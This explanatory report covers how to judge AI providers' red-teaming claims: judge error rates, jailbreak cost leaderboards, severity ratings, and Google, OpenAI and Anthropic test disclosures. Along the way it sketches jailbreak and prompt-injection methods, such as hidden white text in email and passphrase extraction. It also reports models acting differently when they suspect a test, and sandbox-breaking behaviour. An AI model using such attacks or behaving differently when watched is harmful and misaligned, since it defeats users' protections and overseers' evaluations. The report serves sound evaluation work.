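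As a crude example, suppose that in a sample of queries, one in 10 has more than a one in a billion chance of producing the output, one in 100 has more than a one in 10 million chance, and one in 1,000 has more than a one in 100,000 chance. Each time the queries become 10 times rarer, the probability of the output rises 100 times. If the pattern continues, about one query in 10,000 will have more than a one in 1,000 chance, although no query in the sample came close to that.

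The forecasts worked well in the team's tests, including those where every query in the sample fell below the level of concern. A log-normal curve did worse because it slightly underestimated the most extreme probabilities, and so greatly underestimated how often dangerous queries would appear. The team ran these frequency tests on the probability of revealing keywords, because the probability of a complete output is usually too small to test this way.

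Such a forecast assumes that people will send the same mix of queries after release as in the sample, and that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data. The first assumption could fail if a new group of customers arrives, and it does fail when an attacker uses an optimiser to search for the queries that are rarest in ordinary use. The forecast is therefore better for estimating how often ordinary users will run into a problem than what a determined attacker could achieve.

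### A proof about rare behaviour

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its own theoretical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The probability of triggering it increases with the length of the prompt. Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it completely therefore does not make the model safe against hostile prompts.

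In a simplified version of the argument, the model is a blend of two sources of text, one harmless and one harmful, and the harmful source makes up one part in a million. Suppose an attacker can write sentences that the harmful source is twice as likely to produce as the harmless one. Each sentence doubles the odds that the model will continue in the harmful style. After 20 such sentences the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1.

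The argument assumes the attacker can keep adding sentences that favour the harmful source. The proof shows that a suitable prompt exists but gives no practical way to find it, and the prompt might be longer than a product accepts. The proof also covers only the model, so a separate filter could still block the prompt or the reply. It implies that a very low measured rate does not guarantee safety, but it does not show that any particular product is easy to break.

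### When the judge is wrong

The rates so far assume that the judge recognises a success correctly. When real successes are rare, even a good judge can produce mostly false alarms, as in the audits of fine-tuning jobs. Suppose a team makes 1,000 attempts and five really succeed. The judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures. It will then flag, on average,

(0.90 × 5) + (0.02 × 995) = 4.5 + 19.9 = 24.4 attempts.

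Only 4.5 of these, or 18%, are real. The reported success rate would be 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate of 0.5%.

In principle, the team could correct the rate by subtracting 0.02 from 0.0244 and dividing by 0.88, the difference between the two error figures (0.90 − 0.02). This gives 0.5%. But if the judge really flags 1.5% of failures, the corrected rate should be 1.1%, and if it flags 2.5%, the formula gives an impossible negative rate. People would have to check about 3,000 failures to measure the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point. Reading the 24 flagged replies takes much less work. Stricter questions for the judge, like those Labunets and colleagues wrote for Gemini, can also reduce false alarms.

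Repeated attempts make at least one false alarm more likely. If the judge has an independent 2% chance of marking each failed attempt as a success, a request that never succeeds has an 87% chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* acknowledges that a judge with fewer false alarms might give a more accurate picture of how the success rate grows with more attempts.

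In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their judge by having people read 600 replies to jailbreak attempts. The judge flagged 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. In a random sample of 100 replies from GPT-5.5, it flagged two, both false alarms. The human readers at first counted five other GPT-5.5 replies as successes, but a second, blind reading rejected all five.

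The judge's error rates can also vary between models, which makes a ranking unreliable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. On one system, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures. On the other, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures. The measured success rates are then 60% and 46%, although the systems are equally vulnerable. The researchers recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for every model and type of attack.

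### What a jailbreak costs

An attack success rate does not measure how much an attacker must spend, so in July 2026 FAR.AI published a leaderboard that ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, such as role play, false claims of authority and encoded text, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer.

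They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Combinations that worked on at least half of the requests in a domain moved on to 24 new ones from that domain. Those that again worked on at least half moved on to the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

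| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

The counts refer to combinations of techniques, not separate weaknesses. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release, adds the results of the two searches together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. But many combinations share the same techniques, so a developer might block dozens of them with one fix. Timm and colleagues concluded that the expert's combinations exploited the weak points that random search had already exposed. But 77% of the expert's combinations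 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

The team calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. These figures leave out the work of building FAR.AI's tools and the risk that the provider notices the search and closes the account.

The same tests can give very different cost estimates, depending on the calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs one jailbreak and wants to be confident that it is reliable, adjusting for near-duplicates among the successful combinations. That estimate was $206 for the same model and domain. The models ranked in the same order whenever the team changed its assumptions,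 so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

The $14,200 is a lower bound based on the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak, the true share is probably below three in 1,000, which means an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average to find one. Timm and colleagues converted this into a dollar figure and assigned the same $14,200 to every model and domain in which the random search had found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A longer search without success would have raised the figure. FAR.AI's "hundredfold" gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models compares an average with a lower bound, so the real gap for this kind of search could be much larger.

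The biology results are less reassuring than they look because the judge missed a third of the real successes that people had identified in that domain. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, too low to count as universal. They can't have been perfectly even, because ten expert combinations passed the test in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the judge's errors may have hidden some universal jailbreaks, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more than they counted.

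The leaderboard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target, including GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Timm and colleagues excluded them because of their cost, but note that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The lower bound therefore does not apply to an attacker who runs an optimiser. Five days after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers consistently find ways around leading developers' safeguards. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.

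Within these limits, the leaderboard is good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had much weaker safeguards than the other two models tested in July 2026. The team tested all four with the same combinations, and the differences were too large for judge error to explain. All four companies have since released newer models.

### How much harm a jailbreak allows

Success rates and prices don't show how much damage an attack can do. CAISI's average success rate of 57% combined the harmless email with the theft of a user's files, which succeeded less often than the average but would do far more harm. The average also doesn't show that running a malicious program on the user's computer was both serious and often successful.

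In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a draft system for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the system concerns attempts to get around cybersecurity safeguards, so it is not designed to rate a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon. The system scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four components, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

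| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing better than existing models or tools offer | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model throughout | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
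| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Their sum gives an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline might work every time and be easy to find, but it would still score 0 for capability gain if the attacker could buy an equally good service on the black market. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful, but that the usual policies and security ratings are enough to deal with it.

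A jailbreak's rating can fall over the years while its success rate stays the same, because the comparison is with the tools that exist at the time. A rating therefore needs a date, and it needs a success rate beside it because none of the four components measures how often the jailbreak works.

Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar framework when it re-released Claude Fable 5 after a temporary withdrawal. Tom's Hardware noted the close resemblance but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's version. The Forum is accepting comments on its draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. A red team can still record the four scores separately in its own report, with the reasons for each, so that a reader who disagrees with the capability gain score can see how much it affects the rating.

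## Judging a provider's claim of regular adversarial testing

Most customers have to judge a provider's testing from a sentence saying that the company regularly red-teams its models, without seeing attack success rates or severity scores. A provider could truthfully write that sentence after a few hours of typing prompts into a chat window, or after months of optimised attacks on every part of the product. Customers can only tell the difference by asking for details.

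### Eight questions, in order

The order of the questions matters because the customer needs the early answers to interpret the later ones. For example, the customer can learn little from a 1% success rate without knowing what the testers attacked and how often they tried.

| Question | A good answer | What a vague answer can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Which surfaces and attackers? | A list of what the testers attacked, what they left out and whom they imitated | They used only the chat window, although strangers can reach the model by email |
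| Which version? | The exact model and settings, and which safeguards were on | The results come from an earlier model or a stricter configuration |
| How much effort? | Hours, attempts, distinct scenarios and the testers' skills | One person spent an afternoon on it |
| Did the attackers adapt and use optimisation? | They saw the results, revised their attacks and ran new searches with the defences on | A script replayed last year's prompts |
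| What did they find? | Success rates with denominators, including the worst ones | There were many successes, none of which the provider considers critical |
| What did the provider fix and retest? | The repairs, and the results of new attacks on the repaired version | The provider blocked one wording of the attack |
| Who checked? | Named outsiders, their access, who paid them and whether they may publish | The team that built the safeguards graded them |
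| What have outsiders found since release? | Reported flaws, with the dates of report and repair | A known flaw stayed open for months |

A provider's answer about which version it tested can quickly go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, updated the version in ChatGPT in August, and then published a separate document on the updated model, with new sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. Customers should expect a similar document whenever a model changes under the same name.

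Outside testers may also receive a version of the model that is never released. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November 2026 models, the blogger thezvi notes that the evaluator METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. That is a cautious way to measure dangerous abilities, but a refusal test on an early version is weak evidence of how the final one will respond.

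A large figure can show how much effort went into testing without showing what the testing found or which attacks it covered. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or about 29 days on a thousand of them. This is far more than most attackers could afford, but the figure doesn't show how many jailbreaks the search found. It also covers only universal jailbreaks, so a customer worried about instructions hidden in emails learns nothing about that risk.

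Comparisons with an earlier product can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Both can be true if the filters now make fewer mistakes about legitimate requests, but filters that had become more permissive would also block less. To rule that out, a provider needs to run the same attacks against both versions, add new attacks tailored to the later one, and publish how many got through.

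A useful answer does not have to be long. Using the effort planned earlier for the email assistant and some invented results, the company could write:

- Four people attacked the release version by hand for 126 hours, and programs sent 32,000 queries in 40 scenarios, with all safeguards on.
- Attacks hidden in incoming email succeeded in six scenarios.
- After repairs and a new search, attacks still succeed in one, so the assistant now asks the user before it forwards an attachment.
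- Nobody tested attachments in languages other than English.

This would tell a customer much more than "regularly red-teamed", and would not help anyone copy an attack.

### Google's statements of 2025

In March 2025, news sites reported the attack that used Gemini's fine-tuning interface. Google did not respond to it directly. According to Android Authority's *Gemini hackers are using its own tools against it* (2025), a spokesperson called defending against this class of attack "an ongoing priority" and pointed to existing safeguards. Google also said it regularly tests Gemini against such attacks in internal red-teaming exercises.

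This shows that Google's own staff run tests, including tests for prompt injection. It omits the surfaces and model versions tested, the effort spent, the methods and the results. Customers also could not tell from it that the reported leak was still open, and Google did not restrict the service until early April.

IT Brew's *In summary* reports a similar statement from Google in July 2025. A researcher had shown 0din, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws in AI products, how to hide white text in an email so that Gemini's summary included a false security alert. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was "constantly hardening our already robust defenses" through red-teaming exercises that train its models. This adds only that the exercises contribute to training. The spokesperson gave no figure to support "robust", and a researcher at the security company Immersive could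 still reproduce the attack five days after 0din published it. In his trial, however, the summary began by mentioning a hidden warning in the email, which might have alerted a careful reader.

A Google spokeswoman had given much the same assurance about other attacks on Gemini, according to Dark Reading's *Google's Gemini AI Vulnerable to Content Manipulation*. In one of them, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer told Gemini to keep a passphrase secret. It refused to reveal its system prompt, but disclosed the passphrase when they asked for its "foundational instructions". An answer that a company gives to unrelated findings can't help customers judge any of them.

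Google's technical publications are far more informative than its press statements. Shi and colleagues named the surfaces (email and calendar), the model versions and the search methods. They also published unfavourable results, including one method's 94.6% success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash in the calendar scenario. The press statements gave no indication that the rate was so high, or that Google had measured it so carefully.

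A post on Google's security blog lists the protections around the model: classifiers that look for malicious instructions, reminders to the model to ignore them, removal of suspicious links, and a request for confirmation before risky actions such as deleting a calendar event. It also mentions manual and automated red teams. The post gives no success rate for attacks on any of these protections. Its only percentage, "more than 99.9%", is the share of spam, phishing attempts and malware that Gmail blocks, which is a different problem.

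The technical paper therefore measures the model without most of the surrounding protections, which the blog post describes but does not measure. Neither publication gives the success rate of an adaptive attack on the whole product, which is the figure a customer most needs.

### OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.6

OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection comes with numbers, although they vary widely from test to test.

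| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded | How the test relates to the model's training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | Same attacker |
| GPT-Red's new attacks in the scenarios of the 2025 injection competition | Under 4% | Same attacker, new scenarios |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks, sent directly | About 4% | Same attacker, and a type of attack that it found during its own training |
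| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Under 23% | Same attacker |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and one held-out field | From 11% to almost 50% | Material that OpenAI kept out of training |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition, replayed | None | Different attackers, but old and fixed text |

The 0.05% comes from OpenAI's public announcement, and the 23% from MIT Technology Review. The other figures are in the technical paper or derived from it. The announcement does not include the results on held-out material, which are the worst in the table.

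GPT-Red was the main tester of GPT-5.6 and also generated many of the attacks used to train it. A low attack success rate could therefore mean that GPT-5.6 resists injections in general, or that it has learned to recognise the kind of attack GPT-Red generates. Earlier OpenAI models had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the improvement from one version to the next has the same two possible explanations.

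Wallace and colleagues kept some material out of training to help show whether GPT-5.6 had only memorised particular attacks. They ranked one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each field, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which the model uses many tools to work on software. GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender ranged from just over 50% to 89% on these tests. Some of the failures may be grading errors, since the researchers acknowledge that noise can prevent any model from scoring 100%.

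These tests show that GPT-5.6 could apply what it learned to unfamiliar tasks and stronger attacks, but not how it would cope with an attacker whose methods differ from GPT-Red's. The replayed human attacks were meant to help test this. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, including one that the grader wrongly marked as successful, according to the people who inspected it. But people wrote these attacks for 2025 models, and nobody revised them after seeing GPT-5.6's replies.

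The attacks may also have been weak to begin with, since many of the competition's successful attacks failed on a second try. If OpenAI's 13% success rate for human attacks on GPT-5.1 comes from such reruns, the older model already resisted 87% of them, and the improvement is much smaller than "100% robustness" suggests.

The missing test is a new, adaptive attack by someone who had no part in the training. A group of skilled people with access to GPT-5.6's replies could do it, or a team could run a search like that of Nasr and colleagues. The rate of under 4% is also an average over attempts, so an attacker who can retry will succeed more often.

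Two features of the evaluation count in OpenAI's favour. The competition scenarios left out the product's other protections, so real attackers would probably succeed less often. OpenAI also checked that GPT-5.6 had not become robust by refusing legitimate work, and reports no loss of ordinary abilities.

On the eight questions, the Google statements and the OpenAI claim compare as follows.

| Question | Google's press statements | Google's technical publications | OpenAI on GPT-5.6 |
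|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaces and attackers | Type of attack only | Email and calendar, attacked by a stranger | Web pages, email, files, images and tools, attacked by a stranger who controls a small part |
| Version | "Gemini" | Named versions | Named version, without the product's other protections |
| Effort | "Regularly" or "constantly" | Queries and cost per attack | Partly: attempts, but few totals |
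| Adaptive and optimised | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Findings | None | Detailed, including bad results | Detailed, but the worst are only in the paper |
| Fixed and retested | "Hardening" | Yes, with the same search methods | Yes, mostly with the same attacker |
| Who checked | Google | Google | OpenAI |
| Found by outsiders | Not addressed | Partly: the paper cites the fine-tuning attack | Little on prompt injection |

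Google's press statements provide almost no evidence of robustness. Its technical publications and OpenAI's paper are good evidence of serious testing, and OpenAI's paper also supports the narrower claim that GPT-5.6 is much more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessors. Neither company had an independent team repeat its main results.

OpenAI has since made a similar claim about attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a model without the same safeguards. *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in an internal adaptive test, automated red-teaming succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both the model and its safeguards changed between the two tests, so the figures do not show which change helped. A customer should also ask whether OpenAI used the automated attacker to develop the new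 safeguards, and whether anyone has tried a different attacker.

### What the newest system cards answer

A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, risks and tests. In system cards from late 2026, developers answer more of the eight questions than they do in press statements, but which ones they answer varies by company.

Anthropic's cards give the most detail on results with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production. Among the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work and refused malicious requests least often. In long conversations, its handling of biological weapons had improved, but its handling of surveillance and influence operations had become worse. A company that only wanted to reassure its customers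 would have left these results out.

On cyber safeguards, Anthropic writes that it has not found evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak", and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses nearly the same words about Fable. This does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and it does not apply to Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards. A customer should ask how many jailbreaks the testers found at each level of severity and how long they searched.

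OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates tests by type of attack, with sections on static jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns and prompt injection. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes sections on threat modelling and a change log, which help answer the questions about attackers and versions.

In a passage of the GPT-6.2 card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also says it adjusted the models' refusals of high-risk requests after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". He considers the problem only partly solved. Newer models are therefore not always harder to attack, so a customer who upgrades cannot assume that the previous version's test results still hold.

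| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces | Single and long conversations, coding, computer use, prompt injection | Static and multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection |
| Version and safeguards | Says which tests left out production safeguards | Keeps a change log for GPT-6.2 |
| Bad results | More help with surveillance and influence operations in long conversations | Regressions in jailbreak resistance |
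| Response | Wider safety margin in the cyber filters, at the cost of blocking some honest work | Adjusted refusals for high-risk requests |
| Outside testers | UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design for Mythos 5.2 | UK AISI and Apollo Research for GPT-6 Astra, mainly on alignment |

The last row shows why a list of outside testers is not enough. Alignment testing checks whether a model misbehaves when no one is attacking it, so a good result does not mean the model resists jailbreaks. METR's work on Anthropic's models mostly concerned their ability to speed up AI research.

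Both companies also report that their newest models more often seem to treat a situation as a test. Anthropic warns that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security. A model might refuse an attack during red-teaming because the situation looks artificial, then comply when the same attack arrives in a customer's mailbox. Copying real products closely, as OpenAI did for its vending-machine test, should reduce the problem.

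### What outside testers add

SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, provides a clear recent example of a useful outside test. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave it access on 26 October and released the model on 17 November. SecureBio received several versions, including one with the biological filters around the model switched off and one with no biological safeguards at all.

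Within four days, SecureBio reported that the version without filters rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. Earlier models had refused such requests in the same set-up. Versions with all the production safeguards refused them throughout, so anyone who tested only the finished product would have missed the weakness. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request on the task.

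This answers most of the eight questions, with dates. The retest is the weakest part. It reused the benchmark that had revealed the problem, and the final report came a week after the updated version, which left little time for an adaptive search.

Gray Swan, the company behind several of the public injection competitions, launched a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It covers 78 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. In tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, single attempts succeeded 1.4% and 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released at about the same time. These single-attempt figures are a low estimate of what a persistent attacker could do. iAfrica reports that such safeguards also weakened under sustained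 pressure in the tracker's tests.

Gray Swan also runs contests in which people can adapt their attacks. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success. A provider that hired one of these participants at random would probably get a tester who found nothing, even though the models had thousands of weaknesses between them. The result for GPT-6.1 Terra gives some independent support to OpenAI's claim that its recent models are hard to break, although it concerns a later model than GPT-5.6.

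Gray Swan has conflicts of interest. Gray Swan (2026) says it also carries out private evaluations for AI laboratories and developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The company also evaluates its own product, since the tracker's change log lists results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron that uses Gray Swan's Cygnet.

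However, Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests, keeps editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. Its results also do not favour its partner Nvidia, whose Nemotron model did worst in both the November contest and the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection. The tracker's data is therefore worth using, though a close ranking that favours a client needs independent confirmation.

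Other evaluators have similar ties. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the non-profit received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, in unconditional donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had not done any paid evaluations. Readers can use these details to judge a conflict of interest that remains despite the disclosure.

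Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the standard that Transluce follows and that a group of evaluators wrote for themselves. He objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. A harder problem is that a developer decides who may test its next model. An evaluator who writes a harsh report could lose access, and disclosing past payments would not reveal that pressure. Laws that guarantee access would remove much of the pressure, as would testing released products, which anyone can buy.

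OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 show what evaluators can currently obtain. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These are good terms for a published report, but thezvi points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The first assessments also focus on models during training and internal use, so they will provide little evidence about whether customers can jailbreak the finished product.

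Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the science and independence of such work. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's arrangement will lead to meaningful oversight. These doubts are a reason to consider what an evaluator could see and publish, as well as who it is.

Bug bounties pay anyone who reports a flaw, which avoids the problem of the provider choosing the testers in advance. They also continue after release. Google says its reward programme helped it assemble the attacks it uses to train its filters. But the provider usually sets the rules and the payments, so a small number of reports may mean only that the programme pays badly or excludes jailbreaks. A customer should ask what the programme covers, how many valid reports it received and how long the fixes took.

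### Is it security theatre?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* concludes that red-teaming has value, but that presenting it as the answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer.

The argument for the harsher verdict is that providers control almost everything a reader sees. They choose which surfaces to test, who tests them and what counts as success, and they can publish the good results while describing the rest as "ongoing work". No common standard requires more of them. Google's press statements fit this description well, since the company could have issued them without running any new tests.

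The testing behind such a claim can have real effects. SecureBio's report led OpenAI to change a model less than two weeks before release, and Google found through automated attacks that training on old attacks had protected Gemini much less than static tests suggested. The publicity is more often for show than the testing is. A practical way to judge a provider's claim is to ask for a case in which its red team changed or delayed a release, since a company that tests seriously should have several.

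Providers have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret. A published jailbreak helps attackers until the provider fixes the flaw, and sometimes afterwards, because similar wordings may still work. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that nobody else can use its abilities. Test questions also lose their value once developers can train on them, so an independent organisation like Gray Swan keeps its own hidden.

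None of this justifies withholding the number of attempts, the surfaces tested, the model version or the success rate. An attacker gains little from learning that an injection worked in 6 of 40 scenarios. SecureBio described the configurations, the dates and the type of weakness without revealing how to exploit it. When even a summary would be risky, the provider can let an outside evaluator see the details and publish its conclusions, as Apollo plans to do.

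### What the law makes checkable

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers for breaches.

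A regulator can therefore ask to see the records behind a claim of regular testing, but a customer can't, because the Act does not make the full documentation public. The Act also sets no minimum number of testing hours or maximum attack success rate, so a provider can comply and still have a model that is easy to attack.

American state laws rely more on publication. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

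These laws help with the questions about versions, findings and outside testers, but only for catastrophes such as mass deaths. A prompt injection that makes an assistant forward one person's passport number is far below that threshold. For ordinary risks, a business customer's best option is the contract. It can require written answers to the eight questions, new answers whenever the model changes, and notice of any reported flaw that the provider has not repaired within an agreed number of days.
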